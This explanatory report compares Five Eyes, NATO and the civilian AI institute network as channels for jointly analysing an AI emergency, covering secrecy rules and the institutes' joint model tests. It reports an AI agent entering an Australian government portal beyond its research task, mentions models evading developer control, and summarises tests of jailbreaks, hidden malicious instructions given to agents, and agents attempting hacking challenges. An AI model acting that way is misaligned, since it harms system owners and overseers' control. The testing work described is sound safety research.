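# Five Eyes, NATO or the civilian AI institutes: which channel for joint analysis of an AI emergency

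## The question and the three channels

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and governments must judge within hours or days what is happening. Few governments can do this alone. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). People who know how to test these models are scarce everywhere, and the evidence may be spread across several countries, some of it secret. These difficulties explain the interest in joint analysis, in which technical and intelligence experts from several governments assess the same evidence together. Allied governments already have three channels they could use: a network of civilian AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models; Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and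 the United States; and NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance.

On the first day of an emergency, an official has to decide whom to call abroad, over what line, and with what evidence. The official may have little evidence, as an Australian case from 2026 illustrates. On 18 June an AI agent (a model that carries out a task on its own, browsing and running code) got into a medical statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was researching public spending on medicines during internal work there. The government's own systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI reported it on 10 September, twelve weeks later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September, as Reuters reported in *Australia says OpenAI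 agent hacked into government website* (2026). OpenAI said its review had found access to aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and no evidence of access to patient records. Albanese said three other government websites might be affected.

Suppose OpenAI had sent word the same afternoon. An official in Canberra could have called the American institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose staff test models of this kind. Or a colleague in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, could have used a classified line to ask the US National Security Agency (NSA) whether anyone had seen the same pattern elsewhere. Ordinary email might be adequate for sending a web server's access records but not an intercepted message. Nobody in Canberra would yet have known whether this was a research tool going further than its task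 required, a stolen model, or a foreign intelligence service using one.

Some writers define an emergency by its damage instead. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) consider outcomes such as a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or one that evades its developer's control and gathers resources for itself. They expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. This definition suits their purpose, which is prevention, but it works badly as a trigger for a phone call because nobody knows the extent of the damage on the first day. The Australian breach falls far below their threshold, but it took an investigation to establish that.

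There is no agreed trigger for treating an AI incident as an emergency, so for now the decision falls to whoever happens to be contacted. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes the lack of clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response, and urges governments and developers to agree on a definition. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a humanitarian emergency worker asks who decides that an incident has become an international emergency.

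### What joint analysis needs

Investigators first need the model and its logs, the records of its instructions and each step it took. Without them, a government can see what happened to the victim's computers but has to guess why. In the Australian case, OpenAI held both. Governments often cannot force companies to hand them over. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to know in late November 2026 what leading developers were seeing in their own research, he spoke to the head of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind himself (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

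Reporting laws help with the first notice, and Zhang and colleagues list the deadlines. The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires one within 72 hours of a safety incident. The EU code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with binding EU law. None of these rules obliges a company to tell the Australian government anything. As The Future Society's *AI security policy* puts it, "reporting is not response", and the United States has no federal plan for what follows when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

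The analysis also needs people who can test the model. They have to run it again on the same task, change one condition at a time, and see whether the harmful step recurs. Running a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and a government without its own supply has to use the machines of the developer it is investigating. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. The French institute recommends first settling what decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step, then starting with light tests that show whether a deeper look is worthwhile. It wrote this advice for routine evaluation, but the advice seems even better suited to an emergency.

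The analysts also need a communication line secure enough for the most sensitive item any of them holds, and the rules for sharing secrets between states determine who may use it. Last, someone needs the authority to warn the public, take a service offline or press a company to withdraw a model. An article on Australian crisis planning in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls for decision procedures agreed in advance and clarity about who can authorise what. It also recommends using existing defence and foreign-ministry channels for AI incidents, with practical lines to foreign partners, especially the United States.

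Which of these needs is most pressing depends on the event. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services offline at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were still under way. He also said November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The victim held the technical evidence, and nobody had publicly named a model. In a case like this, secret intelligence about the attackers could be more useful than a developer's logs, at least until someone knows which developer to ask.

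### The three channels

The institute network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves in their mission statement as technical organisations and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They did not include emergency response. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name fits its work on joint tests and shared methods. The network is still a meeting place for national bodies that answer to their own governments. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests"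 there.

Five Eyes is harder to pin down because people use the name for at least three things. The core is an intelligence-sharing arrangement among agencies such as the NSA and Britain's GCHQ. The second is a partnership of cyber security agencies, whose job includes issuing public warnings. Six of their heads, two of them American, signed the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) in June. All but the head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency work inside their country's electronic intelligence agency, so most of these organisations do both secret and public work. The third is the Five Country Ministerial, a yearly meeting of home affairs, security and immigration ministers that last met in Sydney in August 2026. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) states that the ministerial deals with policy cooperation and is not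 part of the core intelligence-sharing arrangement. A news story that "Five Eyes" has discussed AI could refer to any of the three, but only the core arrangement exists mainly to share secret intelligence.

NATO's thirty-two member states make every decision by consensus, after consultation, according to its website. The founding treaty required unanimity only for admitting new members, and the practice later spread to all decisions, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO’s decision process has an Achilles’ heel*. Under Article 4 of that treaty, any member that thinks its security is under threat can ask the others to consult. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* describes consultation as a way to exchange views and information before the allies agree on anything, so the need for consensus is less of an obstacle to sharing evidence than to issuing a joint finding.

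The three memberships overlap less than one might expect among countries that all think of each other as friends.

| Member | Institute network | Five Eyes | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | No | No, though 23 of its 27 states are members |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No |
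| South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | No |
| The other 28 NATO states | 22 of them, through the EU's seat only | No | Yes |

The network still had the same ten members when they met in Seoul in July 2026. Four of them belong to Five Eyes and four to NATO. Because Canada, the UK and the US belong to both, only five of the ten are in either alliance. New Zealand is the only Five Eyes member without a seat in the network.

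### The argument for the alliances, and against them

The first argument for using an alliance is that the evidence may be secret. If the first sign of an AI-enabled attack is an intercepted conversation or a report from a spy, the government that holds it will not share it on a video call with nine civilian institutes. Five Eyes and NATO have networks built to carry secrets and staff with security clearances (government permission, after vetting, to see secrets up to a given level). Their staff have also handled such evidence together many times, and that experience may matter as much as the equipment. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, says that whether a crisis leads to effective governance depends partly on established pathways for coordination. It argues in the same work that institutions can activate their own protocols without waiting for states to negotiate something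 new. A civilian network that has never handled an emergency would have to work out its procedures during one.

The first argument against using Five Eyes or NATO is that each leaves out members of the institute network listed in the table. Moving to Five Eyes would exclude the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, and add New Zealand. Losing the EU would be particularly awkward because developers send it their incident reports under the rules described above. Moving to NATO would keep France but exclude Australia, the only country in the table whose prime minister has announced that an AI agent broke into a government website.

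A military remit, meaning a mandate that defines the task as defence or intelligence work, also shapes which risks, people and outputs count. Chatham House makes the general point that the framing of an incident affects its perceived scope, severity and ownership. The job of defence and intelligence analysts is to look for an adversary, but there seems to have been none in the Australian breach, only a model trying to look up answers. Secret findings are also of little use to a hospital or water company that cannot read them, and a developer that cooperates voluntarily may hesitate to give its logs to a foreign intelligence agency.

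Neither argument holds for every emergency. Clearances add little when all the evidence is a company's log files. The complaint about secrecy, for its part, lands harder on the intelligence agencies than on the cyber security agencies next door, which publish warnings as a matter of course. To see how much each consideration weighs, one has to look at what happened in actual cases, and four questions make those cases comparable:

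1. Who could see the evidence? This covers the countries in the room and also the people within each country, since a government may receive a report that its own AI experts lack the clearance to read.
2. How fast did it move? The clock starts when someone first holds the evidence, which may be long before any government hears of it.
3. Who had the model and the experts? A channel can carry a warning perfectly well and still have nobody on it who can test whether the warning is right.
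4. What could governments publish or act on? Some findings support a public alert or an order to a company, while others have to stay in a safe.

For the Australian breach, the answers are bleak on every question but the fourth. Only OpenAI could see what its agent had done, 84 days passed before the government heard, and OpenAI also had the model. The fourth answer is tolerable, since Albanese spoke publicly within a fortnight of the notice. Australia belonged to both Five Eyes and the institute network throughout, but did not hear any sooner through either.

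## How a secret finding passes between allies

Suppose the NSA had intercepted a message that explained the Australian breach. The Australian Signals Directorate might have received it quickly, but could not have passed it straight to the staff of Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. Someone first has to decide how secret such a message is, which countries may have it, who in those countries may read it, and on what equipment. The main argument for using an alliance in an AI emergency is that Five Eyes and NATO settled these questions long ago, though they settled only some of them.

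### Classification and vetting

Officials classify a document by estimating how much harm a leak would do and who would try to steal it. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) gives British officials three tiers. Most government information is OFFICIAL, meaning its loss would cause no more than moderate damage. SECRET is for documents whose loss could threaten someone's life, or seriously damage the country's security or its relations with friendly states. TOP SECRET is for exceptionally sensitive material that hostile states would spend years and a great deal of money trying to get.

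Each tier has its own vetting. Staff need only a pre-employment check to read OFFICIAL documents, including those marked SENSITIVE. "Regular or uncontrolled access" to SECRET documents requires Security Check, and the same access to TOP SECRET documents requires Developed Vetting. That wording seems to allow someone with less vetting an occasional supervised look. An AI institute might need to arrange this if the person who best understands a model has never had a reason to seek a clearance.

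To see a secret document, a reader needs both a clearance and a legitimate reason to use it, which officials call the need to know. The Cabinet Office tells staff to apply the need-to-know test strictly to anything from a foreign partner. The test works well when a team knows its job, but less well on the first day of an AI emergency, when nobody can yet say whether the problem calls for a malware analyst, a biologist or someone who knows how the model was trained.

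The executive decides much of this. The British policy is an administrative scheme that operates within the law but has no statute of its own. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* quotes President George W. Bush's position that the president's authority over such information "flows from the Constitution". A prime minister or president could therefore probably order a finding to be shared more widely in an emergency without new legislation. The ordinary rules still matter because most requests will never reach a prime minister or president.

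### Release markings and originator control

Classification leaves open which foreigners may have a document, so American intelligence agencies add a release marking, a label that lists the permitted recipients. The rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* defines four markings:

- NOFORN, for "not releasable to foreign nationals": no foreign government may have the information in any form unless the agency that produced it agrees.
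- REL TO, followed by "USA" and a list of countries or organisations: those on the list may receive the document and keep it.
- DISPLAY ONLY, followed by a list: those on the list may look at the document but not keep a copy.
- RELIDO: the agency that produced the document leaves the decision to a designated disclosure official, who may work for a different agency.

A Five Eyes document is a REL TO document whose list names the other four countries. The format also allows an American agency to list the nine other members of the institute network, but the agency would have to spell them out or wait for a new short code. The title page of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016) gives agencies up to twelve months to build a change into their automated systems.

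Britain uses national caveats for the same purpose. *Government Security Classifications April 2014*, a page by the civil liberties group Statewatch on an earlier edition of the British policy, quotes the example "TOP SECRET – UK / US EYES ONLY". Unless the originator consents, staff may not show such a document to a national of any country it does not name, even one working in the UK. An AI institute that recruits researchers from abroad could therefore be barred from showing the document to some of its own staff. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* (2024) still lists national caveats among the standard markings.

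All these labels are based on originator control, the rule that whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may receive it. The rule still applies after the document has been shared. When an American agency combines a REL TO list with its originator-control marking, the listed countries receive the document on its first distribution but must ask before passing it on. Nationally classified material also needs the originator's prior written consent before it can enter the NATO system, according to the US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II*.

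Five Eyes combines this rule with unusually generous sharing between its two oldest members. The United Kingdom and the United States signed what they now call the UKUSA Agreement on 5 March 1946, and NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* lists many of the early texts. Representatives of the NSA and GCHQ informally agreed on a revision in October 1956. It is in the same declassified file as *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) by the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB), the British party to the agreement. Under the revision, each side gives the other its intercepts and finished reports "continuously, currently, and without request". Exceptions need the other side's agreement. Either side may withhold information about methods, but has to tell the other roughly what it is withholding.

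Canada, Australia and New Zealand had a lesser position. The agreement did not treat them as outsiders, but Britain and the United States could each pass them an item the other had produced only if the other consented or the two had agreed an exception. Outsiders, which would include France and Japan, could receive an item only if Britain and the United States both approved.

It is uncertain how much of this still applies. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* reports that even after suing for records in 2017, the group had not seen the text of the current agreement. The duty to share in the old text covers only foreign communications and the means of intercepting and decoding them, so it does not cover a government's test of an AI model. If the current agreement has the same scope, Britain and the United States would share an intercepted message by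 default, but would share the test result that explains it only if an official thought to send it.

### The decision to release

When the list of countries cleared to see a document leaves out one that needs it, someone has to request permission to share it. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive that the Federation of American Scientists dates to March 2013, sets out the American procedure. The request goes to the agency that produced the intelligence, where a senior disclosure official or a delegate decides. The agency should generally answer a routine request within seven working days and must explain any delay. If it refuses, it must give written reasons, and the requester can then propose different wording. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve themselves.

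The official applies the tests in ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. Release must fit American foreign policy and bring the United States an identifiable benefit, such as support for an alliance or information in return. The recipient must be able and willing to protect the material about as well as the United States does, and may not pass it on or use it for a new purpose without permission. The United States can be generous, but it decides according to its own interests. A government that wants intelligence about an AI emergency is therefore better placed if it has something to trade, which might be a good test result.

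Several of the finer rules could get in the way of an AI case:

- An agency may not release unpublished intelligence about a "U.S. person" unless privacy and intelligence rules allow it. The term includes American companies, so the name of the developer, perhaps the most useful word in the message, could drop out.
- Intelligence collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs national-security surveillance inside the United States, can go abroad only where the statute or its special court permits. Someone misusing an American model through American servers could well leave traces of this kind.
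- If the intelligence came from another government, that government has to consent.
- Telling a minister or ambassador can require more consultation in Washington than telling an intelligence analyst, because a foreign government might take the disclosure as a statement of American policy.

Agencies usually get round a restriction by writing a sanitised version, which is less secret because it leaves out sources and methods, so more people can read it. Under the ODNI directive, agencies are to separate what they can release from what they cannot when they write the report, for example with a "tearline" between the two. Doing this at the start may determine whether an ally gets something useful in an hour or a week.

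In an emergency, ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* allows the head of an intelligence agency, or a designee, to release intelligence to foreign recipients who would not normally qualify, whatever markings it carries, including those that give the originator control over its release. The agency should try to consult the originator beforehand. If it cannot, it must report the release within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency allows, and within 30 days at the latest.

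That route is open only when there is an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland, and the ordinary procedure is too slow. The guidance gives the example of an event expected within 24 hours that could kill allied civilians or damage a friendly country's critical infrastructure, and it excludes planning for operations further off than that. An AI agent moving through a medical statistics portal would almost certainly not meet this test, and a stolen model that nobody had yet used would probably not meet it either. Governments would still have to judge such events quickly, but the American rule depends on how soon people will be hurt, which the analysts may still be trying to find out.

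### Whose vetting counts

Clearance recognition is one state's agreement to rely on another's vetting when it shares secrets. NATO has the clearest version. Its *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the security of information* (1997) requires each member to set up a national security authority and to vet its own nationals before they start any job that may involve information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. Members follow standards meant to give a common degree of protection. NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* supplies one standard form for requesting confirmation of a person's clearance and another for giving it. A French analyst who joins a NATO team in London does not go through British vetting, because Britain can ask France to confirm her existing clearance.

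That saves a second investigation, but someone still has to send the form, a host has to accept that she needs to know, and the originator has to have released the document to France or to NATO. The agreement covers only information that belongs to NATO, that a member submits to NATO, or that members give each other for a NATO programme, project or contract. Britain and France would need another agreement to compare evidence about a model outside these categories, and the treaty allows them to make one.

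Under British policy, where such an agreement exists, officials recognise the partner's markings and protect its information at least as well as British information of the same level, and the partner may be able to audit them. Without an agreement, officials must protect incoming material to at least the OFFICIAL standard. Even between close allies, classification levels do not match exactly. For example, NATO's agreement refers to a CONFIDENTIAL level, but Britain's present scheme has no tier of that name.

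Five Eyes went further than recognition. In the LSIB file, Canada, Australia and New Zealand accept a common set of handling regulations as a condition of taking part. British and American liaison officers normally have unrestricted access to the parts of each other's agencies that produce intelligence, except areas with material the two sides do not exchange. Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly staffed a centre in Melbourne. People who have worked in the same building for years need little paperwork to trust one another, but this trust developed among signals intelligence staff. A model tester at a civilian institute does not acquire it just because her country belongs to Five Eyes.

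The institute network has no equivalent treaty. Members can rely on any bilateral agreements they have with each other, but most of the network's work has not needed them. Even in the alliances, recognition of clearances only helps people who already have one. NATO's agreement requires vetting before the job begins, so only people their governments have already vetted will be available on the first night of an emergency.

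### The secure network and the room

According to the Cabinet Office, SECRET and TOP SECRET documents need secure networks that run on dedicated equipment in a protected place. The Five Eyes partners had already set up secure channels by the 1950s. The LSIB file describes exclusive telecommunications links between the agencies, shared encryption and courier routes by sea and air. An official without access to the right terminal has to go to a room that has one or wait for someone to bring a paper copy. The NSA cannot send an intercepted message to an institute that has no secure place to read it, even if it wants to.

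AI adds a difficulty that older kinds of evidence did not have. To find out whether a model would do what an intercepted message describes, testers have to run the model with details from the message. If the model is only available on the developer's ordinary servers, entering those details reveals them to the company. That leaves the testers three poor options: remove the details and run a vaguer test, ask the originator for permission, or find a copy of the model on a classified network. A secure line between two governments helps only if one of them also has the model on a classified network.

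### Company secrets and state secrets

Much of the evidence in an AI emergency will be confidential without being a state secret. A developer's test results are confidential because of a contract, or because the law protects trade secrets and information given in confidence. The developer can waive that protection. Information becomes a state secret when a government decides that disclosing it would harm the nation. The American executive order on classification applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, so a developer cannot classify its own test results.

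Other official rules make the same distinction. The UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) states that only a government or an international organisation can originate classified information, and that a contractor who writes a classified document does not become its originator. The *Classification Policy* (2016) of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that unclassified information may still be commercially confidential. NATO lists "Commercial" as an administrative marking for non-classified documents, alongside "Medical" and "Personal".

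The rules change somewhat when a company gives its results to a government institute. British policy covers anything officials receive in the course of their work, including material that private parties entrust to them. The results would normally be classified as OFFICIAL, probably with the SENSITIVE label. Nobody would need a national security clearance to read them, but staff would owe a duty of confidentiality. A report that set out a working method for disabling a power grid could be classified as SECRET, because its loss could seriously damage the security of critical infrastructure. American law separately restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, and the government interprets that law as covering data produced by private individuals. The ODNI directive leaves such data to separate agreements under the Atomic Energy Act.

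American release markings do not apply to ordinary test results either. The ODNI marking rules cover only intelligence and related information, and an older US Department of Defense pamphlet bars the use of NOFORN on other material, with two narrow exceptions, one for naval nuclear propulsion. A CAISI evaluation would therefore not normally carry a release marking unless it drew on intelligence.

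Joint analysis may therefore need two separate permissions. The developer can let Japan see its test results, and the NSA can release an intercepted message to Canada, and neither can block the other. A Canadian official with the highest clearance still has no right to the developer's trade secrets.

### An invented example

In this invented case, testers at the UK AI Security Institute find that a new frontier model from an American company can, without human help, take control of a type of pump that many water companies use. The NSA meanwhile intercepts a message in which two members of a criminal group discuss running that model without its safeguards and mention water companies. The message suggests that someone wants to try the attack that the test showed to be possible. The interception did not fall under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and the company gave the institute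 access on condition that it would not share the results without permission.

The institute labels its result OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, or SECRET if it describes the method closely enough for others to copy. The NSA marks its message TOP SECRET and releases it to the United Kingdom alone. GCHQ can bring the test result onto its own, more secret network, but it cannot move the message to the institute's ordinary computers. A report that combines the two takes the higher classification and the tighter release marking, so some of the testers cannot read the analysis of their own experiment. A careful author would put the test in a separate annex with its own marking.

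The institute can already discuss the test with the company, since the model is the company's. But even an innocent-sounding question, such as "Has any customer been asking about pumps?", may disclose the intercept if the company wonders why a British official thought to ask it. The institute would want the NSA's agreement before asking.

To bring in the rest of Five Eyes, the NSA adds Australia, Canada and New Zealand to the list, which GCHQ could not do alone. Cleared people with a need to know in those three governments, most of them probably in intelligence agencies, can then read the message. Britain can share the test annex itself if the company permits. The NSA also decides whether to tell the company about the message. Because the company is American, the rules on foreign disclosure do not apply to it, but it would need cleared employees to read the original. Otherwise, the NSA would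 have to write a sanitised version. Under the 1956 text, neither side could give intercepted information to anyone who would exploit it commercially without first notifying the other and getting its consent. The drafters may not have had in mind a company repairing its own product, but a cautious lawyer in Washington might still consult the British.

Taking the report to NATO requires the NSA's written consent for the message and Britain's for the test annex, as well as the company's permission. If the old rule on outsiders still holds, GCHQ must also approve releasing the message. Cleared officials with a need to know in the allied governments, including France's, can then read the report. Australian officials cannot, unless the originators release it to Canberra separately. Under the 1997 agreement, members may use NATO secrets only for purposes laid down in the North Atlantic Treaty and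 the decisions made under it. Those purposes are broad, but a French regulator who wanted to cite the report in an order against the company would be wise to ask first. Nobody at NATO could give the message to the company without asking the NSA again.

Before releasing the message to the institute network, the NSA would have to be satisfied that every recipient could protect it and that each release would benefit the United States. It is much more likely to approve a sanitised version, perhaps a warning that criminals may use frontier models against a named type of pump, with advice on which settings to change. All ten members, the company and the water companies could read that version. With the company's permission, the British institute could also send its test result for its counterparts in Seoul or Singapore to check. They would still be unable to check the threat itself, and a British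 official who had read the original message would not be free to tell a colleague in Singapore how sure the Americans were.

The table shows which governments in the network may receive a document with each marking. People at a receiving government's AI institute may still lack the clearance to read it.

| Marking on the finding | Network members reached | Number |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | United States | 1 of 10 |
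| UK / US EYES ONLY | United Kingdom, United States | 2 of 10 |
| REL TO the Five Eyes countries | Australia, Canada, United Kingdom, United States | 4 of 10 |
| Released to NATO | Canada, France, United Kingdom, United States | 4 of 10 |
| Released to both Five Eyes and NATO | Australia, Canada, France, United Kingdom, United States | 5 of 10 |
| Sanitised and unclassified | All, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea | 10 of 10 |

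Now suppose the intercepted message names a water company in Nairobi and says "tomorrow". The emergency rule would allow the head of the NSA to warn the Kenyan government that night, even without a security agreement between the two countries. The NSA would have to send only what the warning required, remove what it could about the source, and use a government-to-government channel. The Kenyan government would have to promise to keep the information secret, which might make it difficult to warn the water company. If the message says "next week" instead, the request probably goes back to the ordinary procedure, with its seven working days and a request for faster handling.

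## The civilian institutes' joint tests, 2024 to 2026

The institute network has used almost no secret material in its joint work. Members have mostly tested publicly available models with publicly available questions, so they have not needed release markings or clearances. This made it easy to include ten members with very different laws and budgets. It also limits how much members can learn from the tests about an emergency, when the model may belong to a company wary of sharing it and some of the evidence to an intelligence agency.

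### How the network came about

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the AI Seoul Summit, where on 21 May 2024 governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. The network launched in San Francisco six months later. In their mission statement, the founders planned joint testing exercises and said they might share the results of their domestic tests. But they attached "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to all four areas of work, so no member promised the others anything specific.

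CAISI hosted the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the network took its new name and turned its attention to measurement. The UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and linked the work to public trust, adoption and jobs. The UK's job as coordinator for 2026 was mainly to turn what members had learned into written guidance, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

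The members also agreed in San Diego that evaluators should settle what a test is for before they build it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state their uncertainty, and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. Clear headline findings would help a minister who has to read a test result quickly. The members left open what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. Canada's institute later took up that question in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry ministry, ISED. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian position is that evaluators should be as open as they can about purpose and method, but withhold details such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber threats. Another institute may need those details in an emergency.

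In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. It covers automated evaluations, in which software puts questions to a model and scores the answers without direct human judgement. It gives advice on choosing a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping logs. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the intended readers as outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. This is useful groundwork, since two institutes that score in the same way can compare results quickly. The document is not an incident manual, and the members plan to work next on better testing of agents.

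### Three rounds of testing

The network has run three joint exercises, the last of them in two parts.

| Exercise | Date | Institutes | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | October–November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks |
| Language test | Under way by January 2025; full report in June 2025 | All members except the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Over 6,000 translated prompts; ten languages |
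| Agent test: data leaks and fraud | Reported in July 2025 | All members except the US | Two models, not named | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agent test: cyber | Reported in July 2025 | Australia, EU and UK ran it; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse it | Two open models, not named | 119 hacking challenges |

The pilot showed how easily competent teams can get different scores for the same model. All three institutes gave it school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and how much text it let the model write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

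On a reading test, the gap had a different cause. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model, and it scored 82.7 on a measure that combines precision and completeness, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. Both approaches are reasonable, because a team that wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model should work hard on the instructions, while a team interested in ordinary users might not. If three governments tested whether a model can sabotage a water pump and got different results only because they had set different limits on the length of its answers, their ministers might think the experts disagreed about the danger.

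The US and UK institutes also compared results on a model before its release, outside the network's exercises. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes separate but complementary tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyber, software and safety. These tests were closer to what an emergency would require than anything in the pilot, because the institutes had to obtain the model from its developer.

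The nine institutes used the language test to check whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Yoo (2025) reported in January, in *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks*, that the work was under way and that the institutes hoped to present findings at the Paris summit the next month. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili, and institutes with native speakers judged the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Other languages usually did slightly worse than English. Results were weakest for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable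 answers to these attempts only about half the time.

The institutes also had a third model judge the answers, to see whether it could replace human reviewers. It disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked about running a DNA test on it. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the test. Such disagreements matter in an emergency because analysts with thousands of transcripts will want a model to read most of them.

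Even the human reviewers had trouble deciding which country's standards to apply. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under Canadian law, some prompts no longer tested for malicious use.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' short summary of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, also reports more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks for an agent. Members used only Mistral Large for the cybersecurity work.

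### From answers to actions

The agent test is more relevant to the incidents of 2026 because it covered what models do as well as what they write. Singapore led the part on leaks and fraud, in which an agent received a task and simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and some were ambiguous, such as a request to post tweets, one of which contained a password.

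In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the stronger agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one 14% to 35%. These rates are low partly because the agents had trouble carrying out harmless tasks. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or could not work the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended in a failure of execution. The results come from a single run in each language, so small differences between languages mean little.

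Annotators reading the same record of an agent's actions sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm. Examples included whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. One judge model's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Both models were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin.

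In the cyber part, which the UK led, agents tried to find hidden pieces of data by breaking into practice systems, with ten attempts at each challenge. The institutes varied the instructions, the tools, the computing budget and the randomness of the models' output, and most of these changes made little difference. One agent ran out of budget in about 81% of its failures on the harder set of challenges, but doubling the budget hardly helped.

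The most useful finding for an emergency is that an agent's results can change from one attempt to the next. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 challenges on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. Investigators who rerun a suspect agent once and see it behave well have therefore learned very little. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts is a reasonable first target for a team short of time.

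The success rates are out of date. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that frontier models had been handling ever longer cyber tasks since late 2024, with the length they could manage reliably doubling every five months, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

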